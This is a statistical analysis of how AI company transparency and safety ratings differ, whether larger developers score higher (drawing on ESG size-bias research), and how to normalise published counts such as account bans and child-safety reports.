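On the transparency index, a developer normally loses one point out of 100 for each missing disclosure, except when another company holds the information. For example, a developer that rents its computing power may not know how much electricity it used to train its model. It can still earn the point by saying so and naming the company that has the figure. This exception probably helps small developers more than those that own their data centres, although any company can use it. Wan and colleagues scored all 13 companies the same way, without adjusting for size.

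Because each indicator is worth one point, a topic's weight in the total score depends on how many indicators cover it. Twenty of the 100 indicators concern training data, while five concern how developers identify and test risks. A developer therefore loses four times as many points for disclosing nothing about its training data as for disclosing nothing about how it identifies and tests risks.

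A missing disclosure does not lower a company's grade on the safety index by a fixed amount. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, but reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D− for that domain and DeepSeek an F. Other evidence may justify the difference. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell a company with poor transparency from one with poor safety practices.

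Z.ai and Alibaba both received an F for risk assessment, which relies heavily on companies' accounts of their own testing, but a C− for current harms, where outside benchmarks supply part of the evidence. Meta did better on risk assessment (D+) than on current harms (D−). These gaps suggest that a company's grade can depend on whether the evidence has to come from the company itself. They do not prove that a lack of disclosure lowered the Chinese companies' grades, because the domains measure different things.

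Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. That domain counts for one-sixth of the overall score, which has a maximum of 4.3, so answering would be worth up to 0.07 points if a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally. This is more than the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which did not. The answers may matter more as evidence for other indicators. In 2026 xAI did not answer for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh, although new incidents and changes at other companies could also explain the drop.

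SaferAI gives 0% for any criterion that a framework doesn't mention. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reproduces part of SaferAI's scoring from July 2025, including the weights. On four equally weighted decision-making criteria, xAI received 75% for naming who is responsible for each risk, 75% for its procedures after an incident, 10% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model and 0% for a management risk committee. Its average was 40%, and would have been 53% without the last criterion. Decision-making made up a quarter of the governance score, and governance a quarter of the total, so the zero lowered xAI's total by less than one point. A framework therefore gets a low total only if it has many omissions or weak commitments.

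Size bias can enter here too, because a 30-person developer that discusses every serious risk at a weekly all-staff meeting would also get 0% for having no committee.

### The results

Scores on the three scales, with a dash where a company was not included, are as follows:

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (of 100) | Safety index, 2026 (of 4.3) | SaferAI framework score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
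| IBM | 95 | – | – |
| Writer | 72 | – | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | 34% |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Amazon | 39 | – | 18% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | 33% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | – |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | 21% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | – |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | – |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | 16% |
| Midjourney | 14 | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | 0.88 | – |
| G42 | – | – | 24% |
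| Microsoft | – | – | 18% |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | – | 11% |
| Naver | – | – | 10% |
| Cohere | – | – | 8% |

Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI appear in all three columns. The average score on the transparency index was 40.69. Companies disclosed least about how they build their models, earning an average of 9.2 of 34 points, compared with 17.8 of 36 for how people use the models.

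No company scored above a C+ on the safety index, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on existential safety, where the highest grade was a D+. The median framework score was 18%, but Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 54% by copying the best provision from any of the twelve companies for each criterion. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from missing commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

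### Why ratings disagree

ESG ratings pose the same problem on a larger scale, since several agencies often score the same company very differently. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon studied six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). They found an average correlation of only 0.54 between the agencies' ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They sorted all the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories, estimated the weight each agency gave to each category and divided the disagreement into three parts:

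- Measurement explained 56%. Agencies use different indicators for the same thing, so one may judge working conditions by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.
- Scope explained 38%. One agency may count lobbying, for example, while another ignores it.
- Weight explained 6%. Agencies differ on how much each category should matter.

They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This could happen on the safety index too, because reviewers can grade the same company in several domains.

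Too few AI developers appear in several indices to calculate similar percentages, but the same three headings help explain the differences. The indices differ in scope. The transparency index devotes a fifth of its points to training data, which has no domain in the safety index, and SaferAI considers just one document per company. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute this to their focus on explicit commitments, since other assessments also count research and system cards.

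The safety index provides a rough test of how consistently the same indicators are scored, because its safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators but its own reviewers assign the grades. Anthropic received 34% from SaferAI and a B− from the reviewers, which is about 63% of the maximum on their scale. The reviewers also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, reversing SaferAI's order. Some of the difference may come from revisions that several companies made to their frameworks between the two assessments. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because SaferAI measures companies against the practices of nuclear power and aviation, and 34% was the highest of its twelve scores.

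Weight appears to matter less, as it did for ESG ratings. SaferAI weights its four areas equally. Doubling the weight of any one area moves no company by more than two places, and G42 stays third and Cohere last in every case. OpenAI and Anthropic are only one percentage point apart, so OpenAI overtakes Anthropic if either risk identification or risk analysis counts double. The weights can therefore reorder companies with similar scores, but they don't change the broad order. A small developer that objects to its score would usually gain more by challenging what an indicator measures than by challenging its weight.

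### How far two rankings agree

Eight companies appear in both the 2025 transparency index and the 2026 safety index. Their order among the eight is similar but not identical:

| Company | Transparency rank | Safety rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 7 | 8 | 1 |
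| xAI | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The squared differences in rank add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.79. Two random orderings of eight companies would agree at least this closely less than one time in 40.

DeepSeek accounts for half of the total of 18. The transparency index gives credit for technical openness, including a point for releasing a model that anyone can download, as DeepSeek does. The safety index focuses more on plans, governance and testing for dangerous capabilities, and DeepSeek failed four of its six domains. Without DeepSeek, the correlation rises to 0.93.

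The agreement doesn't prove that either ranking measures safety practice accurately, because both depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The scores also come from different dates. The transparency index assessed models current in May 2025, about a year before the institute collected its evidence.

The choice of companies affects the correlation even more. If the safety index had also included IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, ranking them above the other eight in the same order as on the transparency index, the correlation over eleven companies would have been 0.92. If it had ranked them last, in that same order, the correlation would have been about −0.3. Both cases leave the order of the other eight unchanged. The figure of 0.79 therefore applies only to developers that the institute considered capable or important enough to assess, and it is weak evidence of whether the two methods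 would agree on smaller ones.

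## Whether larger companies score higher

Large companies usually receive higher ESG ratings than small ones, a pattern researchers have measured across thousands of firms. Among AI developers, a much smaller group, whether larger companies score higher depends on the index and on which developers count as large.

### The size effect in ESG ratings

Some of the best-known evidence comes from ASSET4, a database of ESG ratings, and from the Refinitiv database that replaced it. One study found that larger companies scored higher in ASSET4, and Refinitiv later claimed to have minimised this bias. Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023), in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data*, repeated the test on the new database and found that larger companies still scored higher. A fund that buys the best-rated companies in each industry may therefore unintentionally favour large ones.

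Three researchers affiliated with the asset manager Robeco, He, Lohre and van Zanten (2025), in *Sustainability Matters*, ran the same kind of test on Refinitiv ratings. They drew on 3,973 companies and 20,693 yearly observations from 2010 to 2022. They measured size in four ways: employees, total assets, revenue and stock market value. They also recorded two signs that a company has resources for reporting, namely a committee on social responsibility and reports that follow the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used reporting standard. Their model, in simplified notation, is:

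rating = α + company + year + (β₁ + sector + market) × size + β₂ × reporting resources + β₃ × controls + error

The company and year terms give each company and each year its own starting level. The sector and market terms allow the relationship between size and rating to differ across industries and between emerging and other markets. The controls include profitability, debt and environmental certificates. β₁ is the average difference in rating associated with a difference in size among companies that are alike in the other respects. The model uses size from the previous year because the aim is to explain a rating by how large the company already was.

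β₁ was positive and statistically significant for all four measures of size. Companies with a social responsibility committee also had higher ratings, as did companies in developed markets.

β₁ would be close to zero if large companies scored higher only because they had more resources for reporting, and if the model measured those resources perfectly. β₁ is not close to zero, but the two measures of resources are crude. A yes/no record of a committee cannot distinguish a company with two people writing reports from one with fifty, so β₁ probably still includes some of the advantage of a large reporting team. The committee may also improve what the company does, in which case β₂ partly reflects real differences in practice. Both research teams call their result a size bias, but in the terms used here they found a size effect, and the model does not show how much of it is bias.

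### A score that does not favour large companies

He and colleagues then replaced the ESG rating in their model with a score for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 United Nations aims for people and the environment. Robeco produces this score, which runs from −3 to +3. Its analysts first judge what a company sells, so a clean water supplier tends to score above a thermal coal supplier. They then look at how the company operates and whether it has been involved in scandals. If a company scores negatively on any goal, its lowest score becomes its total, so good work on one goal cannot offset serious harm to another.

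Larger companies did not score higher on this measure, and they scored slightly lower when size was defined in certain ways. The link was strongest for total assets, where a one-unit increase in the size variable was associated with a score 0.065 points lower. The scale spans six points, so this equals about 1.1 points on a 100-point scale (0.065 ÷ 6 × 100), which the researchers consider too small to matter economically. Neither measure of reporting resources had a significant effect.

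This small penalty appears to come partly from visibility, because the public is more likely to hear about a large company's scandals. When the researchers removed scandals from the score, the size coefficients shrank by at least half, and the coefficient for total assets fell to about 0.5 points out of 100.

The difference between Robeco's score and ESG ratings is smaller than it appears. In a separate test on 2023 data from the rating company MSCI, a one-unit rise in total assets was associated with an ESG rating about 1.2 points higher out of 100, after accounting for developed and emerging markets. This is close in size to the 1.1-point penalty for large companies in Robeco's score, although the data differ and a point may not mean the same on both scales. Still, if that penalty is negligible, the 1.2-point advantage is hardly a serious bias.

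SDG scores also have almost no correlation with ESG ratings, so they measure something different. A large coal company may have excellent safety training and deserve a high mark for it, yet score badly on the SDGs because it sells coal. The lack of a size effect in SDG scores therefore cannot show that large companies' higher ESG ratings are undeserved. It does show that a score need not favour large companies, at least when much of it depends on what they sell. The researchers work for a company with a commercial interest in that conclusion, but they found a similar pattern in MSCI's SDG scores, which correlate only weakly with Robeco's.

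### Three explanations and a way to separate them

Large companies may score higher because they do more safety work. An AI developer that builds a test for dangerous capabilities can reuse it on every later model, so the test costs less per model for a developer with many models. The higher scores would instead reflect size bias if large companies have more people to write down what they do, or if they attract more attention from journalists and politicians, who press them to publish.

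Each explanation leads to different predictions:

| Explanation | Tests that outsiders run themselves | Free help with writing reports | More public attention at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better practice | Large companies do better | Scores change little | Scores change little |
| Capacity to report | No difference by size | Small companies' scores rise | Scores change little |
| Visibility | No difference by size | Scores change little | Scores change |

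An experiment could use the middle column. Researchers would randomly choose half of the large companies and half of the small ones, and pay a professional to document what each already does. Suppose that without this help, large companies score 52 and small ones 40, the same 12-point gap as in the example at the start. With help, small companies score 45 and large ones still score 52. The help doesn't change what the companies do, so the 5-point difference measures the small companies' lack of capacity to report. The remaining 7 points could still come from practice or visibility, and only outside testing of the safeguards could distinguish the two.

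The explanations can also affect each other, since attention may push a company to improve its practice as well as its reports. An experiment lasting several years would have more trouble separating the explanations than one lasting a few weeks.

The ESG studies could not do this because they were observational. The test that removed scandals from the SDG score comes closest, because it measures what remains without a component that depends on visibility. Index makers could do the same for AI developers by recalculating each total without the indicators that depend most on publicity or paperwork.

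### Established firms and startups in the transparency index

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) reports a mean score of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for startups. The published company scores do not support interpreting this gap of almost 11 points as a size effect.

The paper lists six established firms: Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and xAI. It counts xAI because the company now includes the social network X. The six scores total 246, a mean of 41.0. The seven startups are AI21 Labs, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Their scores total 283, a mean of 40.4, so the gap is 0.6 points. The average for all 13 companies is 40.69, exactly as published, so the individual scores are not the problem.

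The likely cause is xAI. Without it, the established firms average exactly 46.4. The paper also gives a median of 33.5 for the startups, which is impossible for seven whole-number scores because the median would be one of those scores. Adding xAI makes eight startups with a median of 33.5, so the researchers seem to have counted it as a startup in these averages, although they describe it as established. However, the mean for those eight is 37.1, not 35.6. Some figures may come from an earlier round of scoring, since one passage gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 instead of their final 46 and 31.

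Moving or removing one company changes the answer:

| Grouping | Established firms | Startups | Lead of established firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 46.4 | 35.6 | 10.8 |
| xAI among the established firms | 41.0 | 40.4 | 0.6 |
| xAI among the startups | 46.4 | 37.1 | 9.3 |
| xAI among the established firms, IBM left out | 30.2 | 40.4 | −10.2 |

IBM's 95 has this much influence because the next-best established firm, Google, scored 41. Scores vary so widely within each group that a standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.6-point gap runs from about 31 points in favour of startups to about 33 points in favour of established firms. With this much variation, researchers would need roughly 100 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 10 points, and far fewer than 200 companies develop prominent models.

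"Established" is also a poor measure of size, because OpenAI and Anthropic count as startups here even though each takes in billions of dollars a quarter. Grouping them with the six established firms gives eight larger developers with a mean score of 40.9 and five smaller ones with a mean of 40.4, so the gap is still negligible.

The comparison also depends on who prepared the report. Among companies that wrote their own, the three startups averaged 57.7 and the four established firms 51.5. Among those whose reports the index team wrote, the four startups averaged 27.5 and the two established firms 20.0. Startups scored higher in both groups but slightly lower overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox, because a larger share of the established firms wrote their own reports, and those reports scored higher on average. This does not prove that startups are more open, since these groups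 contain only two to four companies and a company's size may affect whether it writes a report at all.

Other differences between companies are associated with much larger gaps in score. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that have both a consumer app and a service for other developers. The five that released their main model for anyone to download averaged 50, and the other eight about 35. These groups are just as small and they overlap, so the gaps do not establish a cause either. But a comparison by size could easily pick up the effect of a company's business model instead. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how much each company prioritizes transparency.

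### What large and small developers each disclose

Although their averages are nearly equal, larger and smaller developers may still score differently on individual topics. The percentages below are averages of the topic scores that Wan and colleagues published, first using their own grouping and then counting OpenAI and Anthropic among the larger developers.

| Topic | Established firms (6) | Startups (7) | Larger developers (8) | Smaller developers (5) |
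|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 28% | 24% | 21% | 33% |
| Who uses the model and for what | 21% | 35% | 21% | 40% |
| Risks | 30% | 34% | 38% | 24% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 30% | 43% | 43% | 28% |
| Monitoring after release | 38% | 47% | 45% | 40% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 75% | 61% | 78% | 50% |

Whether smaller developers disclose less about risks and safeguards depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic are counted among them. Both companies disclosed a good deal on these topics, so smaller developers score higher than larger ones when the two are included and lower when they are not.

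The last two columns show much the same split as the comparison between Frontier Model Forum members and other companies, with smaller developers ahead on computing power and larger ones ahead on rules for the model's behaviour. But the smaller developers' averages come mostly from two companies. On computing power, Writer disclosed everything asked and DeepSeek disclosed 44%, while Midjourney and Mistral disclosed nothing.

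Computing power also shows how one easy question can create a size effect. All six established firms earned a point for naming the provider of their computing power, since they use their own data centres, but only three startups named one. On the other eight indicators, startups disclosed slightly more, 21.4% compared with 18.8%. But IBM earned eight of the established firms' nine points on those indicators, and Writer earned eight of the startups' twelve. Without IBM, the established firms disclosed only 2.5%.

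### A German comparison of 39 models

A second source covers more models, but not many more companies. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 AI models for use in the German public sector. The researchers work at Bundesdruckerei, a Berlin company that develops secure technology for public bodies. As part of the comparison, they scored what developers publish about each model on 21 questions, drawn mainly from European rules. The questions include whether the developer describes its training data and measures to reduce bias. Each answer earned up to two points, for a maximum of 42.

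The 27 models from large commercial companies averaged 27.6 points, and the 12 from smaller providers, such as start-ups and research laboratories, averaged 25.3. The gap of 2.3 points is about 5% of the maximum. Scores varied much more among the smaller providers, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5.7 compared with 3.0. Smaller providers had both the lowest score, 18 for a model from Nous Research, and the highest, 38 for Apertus 70B from the Swiss AI initiative. The initiative designed Apertus to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

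A gap of 2.3 points could easily arise by chance even if the 39 models were independent. They are not independent, because they come from only 13 providers, and a company tends to document its models in the same way. For instance, three of Google's Gemma models all scored 31. Counting each as a separate observation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Without the Swiss AI initiative's two models, the smaller group's average would fall from 25.3 to about 23.4, and the gap would almost double.

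The smaller group also mixes two kinds of provider. Some build a model from scratch, while others, such as Nous Research and VAGOSolutions, adapt another company's model. Dalerci and colleagues note that companies that adapt models usually describe their own changes but do not repeat the original developer's information about training data and computing power. Their low scores on those questions reflect their use of an existing model at least as much as their size. A fairer comparison would separate the two kinds or give an adapted model credit for the original model's documentation.

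The difference in spread may be more informative than the difference in averages. Large companies in the German comparison provided similar levels of documentation, while small providers either published very little or made transparency a priority. The transparency index shows a similar pattern, except for IBM. The five Frontier Model Forum members it scored range from 31 to 46, while the startups range from 14 to 72. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a very high one. If so, the average for small developers is a poor guide to any particular one, and a buyer who assumes that a small provider discloses less will often be wrong.

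### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found the clearest advantage for leading developers. Sixteen companies had made eight voluntary promises to the US government, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes/no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024, and the average score was 53%.

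Companies signed in three groups, and those that signed earlier scored higher:

| Signed | Scores (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69.0 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 44.6 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13.3 |

The paper lists Adobe's score as 36.7%, but only a score of 50.0% fits both the paper's average for the September group and its average for all sixteen companies.

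The July 2023 and September groups do not divide neatly by company size. Inflection, a start-up, was in the first group and scored 37%, while large companies such as IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce signed later. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, signed last and scored lowest. The first group consists mostly of companies that were building the most capable models in 2023. They had only about two more months to publish evidence than the September group, so the extra time is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap between the groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises already fit the first group's business better.

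Sorting the same companies by type instead of by date removes the gap. The ten established firms average about 54% and the six start-ups about 53%. But if OpenAI and Anthropic count as large, the twelve large companies average 58% and the four remaining start-ups 38%. This 20-point gap is the strongest sign of a size effect among AI companies in these studies, but it comes from comparing twelve companies with four and depends on a grouping chosen after the scores were known. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of size from that of capability, because the companies that raise the large group's average are mostly those with the most advanced models.

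A smaller or more specialised company can lose points on one promise and gain them on another for reasons unrelated to how careful it is, because some indicators don't fit its business. Eleven companies scored zero on the promise to protect their models from theft, but several of them do little model development, so the promise barely applied to them. Fourteen companies received full marks on the promise to label AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

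The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. One of the 30 indicators was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and most companies that earned this point did so through their Forum membership. This accounts for at most about 3 percentage points of the 34-point gap.

Five of those six members also appear in the transparency index, where they averaged 38 out of 100, slightly below the other eight companies' average of 42. IBM came first in the index with 95 but scored 53% on the White House promises. The two studies share some researchers and both use yes/no indicators, but they cover different topics. The White House promises focus less on how companies build their models and more on testing and security, where the leading developers have more work to report. The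 choice of topics can therefore create, remove or reverse an apparent size effect, even if every indicator is scored correctly.

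## Dividing by a measure of size

Besides the documents that indices score, developers publish quantities, such as the number of accounts they close and the number of reports of child abuse material they send to the authorities. These counts usually grow with the company, so a direct comparison tends to make large developers look worse. Normalisation makes a quantity comparable across companies of different size, usually by dividing it by a measure of size or exposure, called the denominator. A developer with 40 incidents and 20 million users has 2 incidents per million users. One with 10 incidents and 2 million users has a lower total but a higher rate, 5 per million.

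Division suits counts and sums of money. It doesn't suit index scores, because a company twice as large cannot earn twice as many points.

### Carbon intensity and injury rates

Companies that report on sustainability often give their greenhouse gas emissions as a carbon intensity:

carbon intensity = emissions ÷ revenue, or emissions ÷ units of output

Investors often divide by revenue because most large companies publish it, auditors check it, and they can use it to compare a bank with a steelmaker. But revenue depends on prices. Suppose a steelmaker emits 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to make 1 million tonnes of steel, which it sells at $600 a tonne. Its intensity is 3,333 tonnes per million dollars of revenue. If the price of steel rises to $900, the intensity falls to 2,222, even though emissions and output are unchanged. Emissions per tonne of steel stay at 2 tonnes. Output is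 therefore the better denominator within an industry, but investors cannot use it to compare a steelmaker with a bank.

The US workplace injury rate uses hours worked:

injury rate = (recorded cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked by all employees

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), so a rate of 3 means three cases per 100 full-time workers. Hours are a better measure of exposure than headcount because people face workplace hazards only while working. But the formula treats every hour as equally dangerous. A factory with 15 cases in a million hours has a rate of 3. If it merges with an office whose staff work another million hours without an injury, the rate falls to 1.5, though the factory is no safer. The formula also counts a cut that needs stitches the same as a lost hand.

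Dividing an AI developer's incidents by its number of users has the same weakness. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes creates less risk than someone who leaves an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) running overnight with access to a company's servers. A developer that gains ten million users who only ask for recipes lowers its incidents per user without making its agents any safer.

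### Revenue and AI developers

Revenue is an especially poor denominator for AI developers because it can grow much faster than the activity that creates risk. Anthropic's revenue rose about 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose less than fourfold, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If the company had had 100 incidents in the first period, and incidents had grown in line with compute spending, to 384, then incidents per billion dollars of revenue would have fallen from 86 to 24. That 73% fall would look like an improvement even though safety had not changed.

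Growth in revenue per employee makes a developer's safety effort look worse when that effort is divided by revenue. Anthropic's yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Even if the company had kept the same share of its staff on safety, the number of safety staff per dollar of revenue would have fallen by almost 80%.

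Comparisons between developers can be even less accurate. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of app-store data, found that Claude earned over 40 times as much per user as Google's Gemini on mobile phones, while Gemini had about 25 times as many users. If both apps had the same number of incidents per user, Gemini would have over 40 times as many incidents per dollar of app revenue. Google also earns money from its users elsewhere, so app revenue is a poor measure of how much people use the product.

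### What to divide each published quantity by

A good denominator counts the opportunities for an event to happen, or the pool from which a company draws a resource. Developers seldom publish it:

| Quantity | Best denominator | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Accounts active in the period | Generally not |
| Misuse cases | Conversations and agent sessions screened | Generally not |
| Child-safety reports | Files and conversations screened, or else monthly users | Only user numbers, for some developers |
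| Safety staff | Research and engineering staff | Usually only total staff |
| Compute for safety | Compute for all research and training | Generally not |
| Bug bounties | Hours of outside testing | Generally not |

**Account bans.** Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic (2025), and 690,000 in the first half of 2025. No AI Lockout's *Public Data*, a third-party collection of company figures, gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million, almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic publishes these totals on its Transparency Hub without breaking them down by reason, so the rise could reflect more abuse, more users, stricter enforcement or a wave of fake accounts.

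The number of active accounts would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic does not publish it there. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day* gives a rough scale. At a million sign-ups a day for the whole half-year, Anthropic would have gained 181 million accounts, and the bans would equal about 6% of them. But that pace may not have lasted six months, and some of the banned accounts were older. Dividing by revenue would again be misleading. Bans per million dollars of revenue rose only from about 595 to 699 between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, because large business customers brought in much more money.

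Some useful rates need no measure of company size. Users appealed about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans both in early 2026 and in the previous half-year. The share of appealed bans that Anthropic overturned rose from 3.3% (1,700 of 52,000) to 10.6% (42,000 of 398,000). Either more of the appealed bans were mistakes, or Anthropic became more willing to correct its mistakes. These percentages are approximate because some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

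Developers mostly describe misuse through selected examples. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents case studies from December 2025 to August 2026, and dividing the number of cases by the number of users would measure only how many the company chose to write about. Published percentages can also mislead when their base is unclear. The figure in Jengar (2026), *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic*, is 560 of 832 accounts that Anthropic analysed from March 2025 to March 2026, though the headline suggests it covers all banned accounts. Anthropic banned more than two million accounts in 2025 alone, and the 67% would apply to all banned accounts only if the 832 were a random sample.

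Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint. Revenue is the right denominator for investors who want to know how much income the company could lose by enforcing its rules. But a share of revenue doesn't measure how common misuse is, because one rival laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's answers may spend more money than a million people who ask for something forbidden.

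US law requires companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, more than eight times the 15,079 listed on Anthropic's hub.

OpenAI made about 105.5 reports per million users, based on ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. The report count and the user count come from different dates, and OpenAI probably had fewer users earlier in the year, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher. Anthropic publishes no comparable user number, but its rate would match OpenAI's if it had about 143 million weekly users (15,079 ÷ 105.5 per million). If it had fewer, it made more reports per user than OpenAI. This break-even calculation is useful whenever one denominator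 is missing, because a reader may be able to judge whether a company is above or below the break-even figure without knowing its exact size.

A higher rate would still not show that one service is more dangerous. OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or item, and it also counts supplementary reports. Anthropic found 84% of its cases by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with those of known abuse images. A developer that did not run this check would report far fewer cases and look safer. Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content (5,005 in the second half of 2025) to counting reports (15,079 in the next half-year), so the apparent tripling may be partly due to the change in unit.

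The number of reports a company files can depend more on how much it searches than on how many users it has. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had searched training data for abuse material, and Amazon's reports contained no information that could help police find an offender or a victim. These reports could sensibly be divided by the number of files scanned, but dividing them by Amazon's number of customers would be meaningless. New reporting duties also change the counts. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, a rise that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* links to a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory.

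The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a public denominator, since it obliges online platforms to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier, according to Euronews (2025). OpenAI reasonably warns against using the figure for any other purpose. Dividing its worldwide child-safety reports by this number would give 682 per million, more than six times the rate based on all weekly users, because the number covers only EU users of one feature.

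Disclosures under the Act give readers less information about smaller developers. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly EU users face stricter duties, and ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under them in August 2026, according to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). Anthropic has stated only that it was "well below" the threshold in the six months to October 2025. Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)?* also places the company below 45 million without giving a number. Half a million users and 40 million would both fit that description, and the resulting per-user rates would differ by a factor of 80. The content moderation reports that the Act requires do not make up for the missing information. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai,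 and the company notes that the official templates do not always suit such a service.

Many developers' total headcount is public (Anthropic's is 5,300), but regular and comparable counts of safety staff are not. A count would also need a definition of safety staff, since a developer could include lawyers, content moderators or every engineer who has worked on a safeguard. Research and engineering staff are a better denominator than all employees, because otherwise hiring a sales team would lower the share of safety staff.

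A share of compute depends on the total it is divided by, so readers need to know which total was used. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. If the company's compute later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. No current, comparable share appears to be public for the leading developers. Even if a company published its safety budget, that budget would be a smaller share of its total compute spending, which includes serving customers, than of its research spending alone.

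Some developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws in their systems. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its highest reward from $20,000 to $100,000, but a maximum reward does not show how many flaws people found or how hard they looked. Ten valid findings in 100 hours of testing suggest a weaker system than ten in 10,000 hours, if the testers were equally skilled. Dividing the findings by the developer's number of users would not account for the testers' hours or skill.

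### Two incidents and sixty

Even with the right denominator, a small developer's incident rate is uncertain. Suppose a small developer reports 2 incidents in a year among 5 million users, and a large one reports 60 among 300 million. Their rates are 0.4 and 0.2 per million users, so the small developer appears twice as dangerous.

Incidents happen partly by chance. If they occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Its exact 95% interval takes in every average that fits the observed count reasonably well. For 2 incidents, the upper limit is 7.22, because a developer that averaged 7.22 incidents a year would see 2 or fewer in only 2.5% of years. The lower limit is 0.24, because a developer with that average would see 2 or more in only 2.5% of years. Dividing both limits by the number of users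 gives the intervals for the rates:

| Developer | Incidents | Users | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 5 million | 0.4 | 0.05 to 1.44 |
| Large | 60 | 300 million | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.26 |

The small developer's true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the large developer's reported rate to more than seven times that rate. Two rates can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to test the two counts directly. If both developers had the same true rate, the small one would be expected to have about 1 of the 62 incidents, and it would have 2 or more about 27% of the time. The data therefore do not establish which developer has the higher rate.

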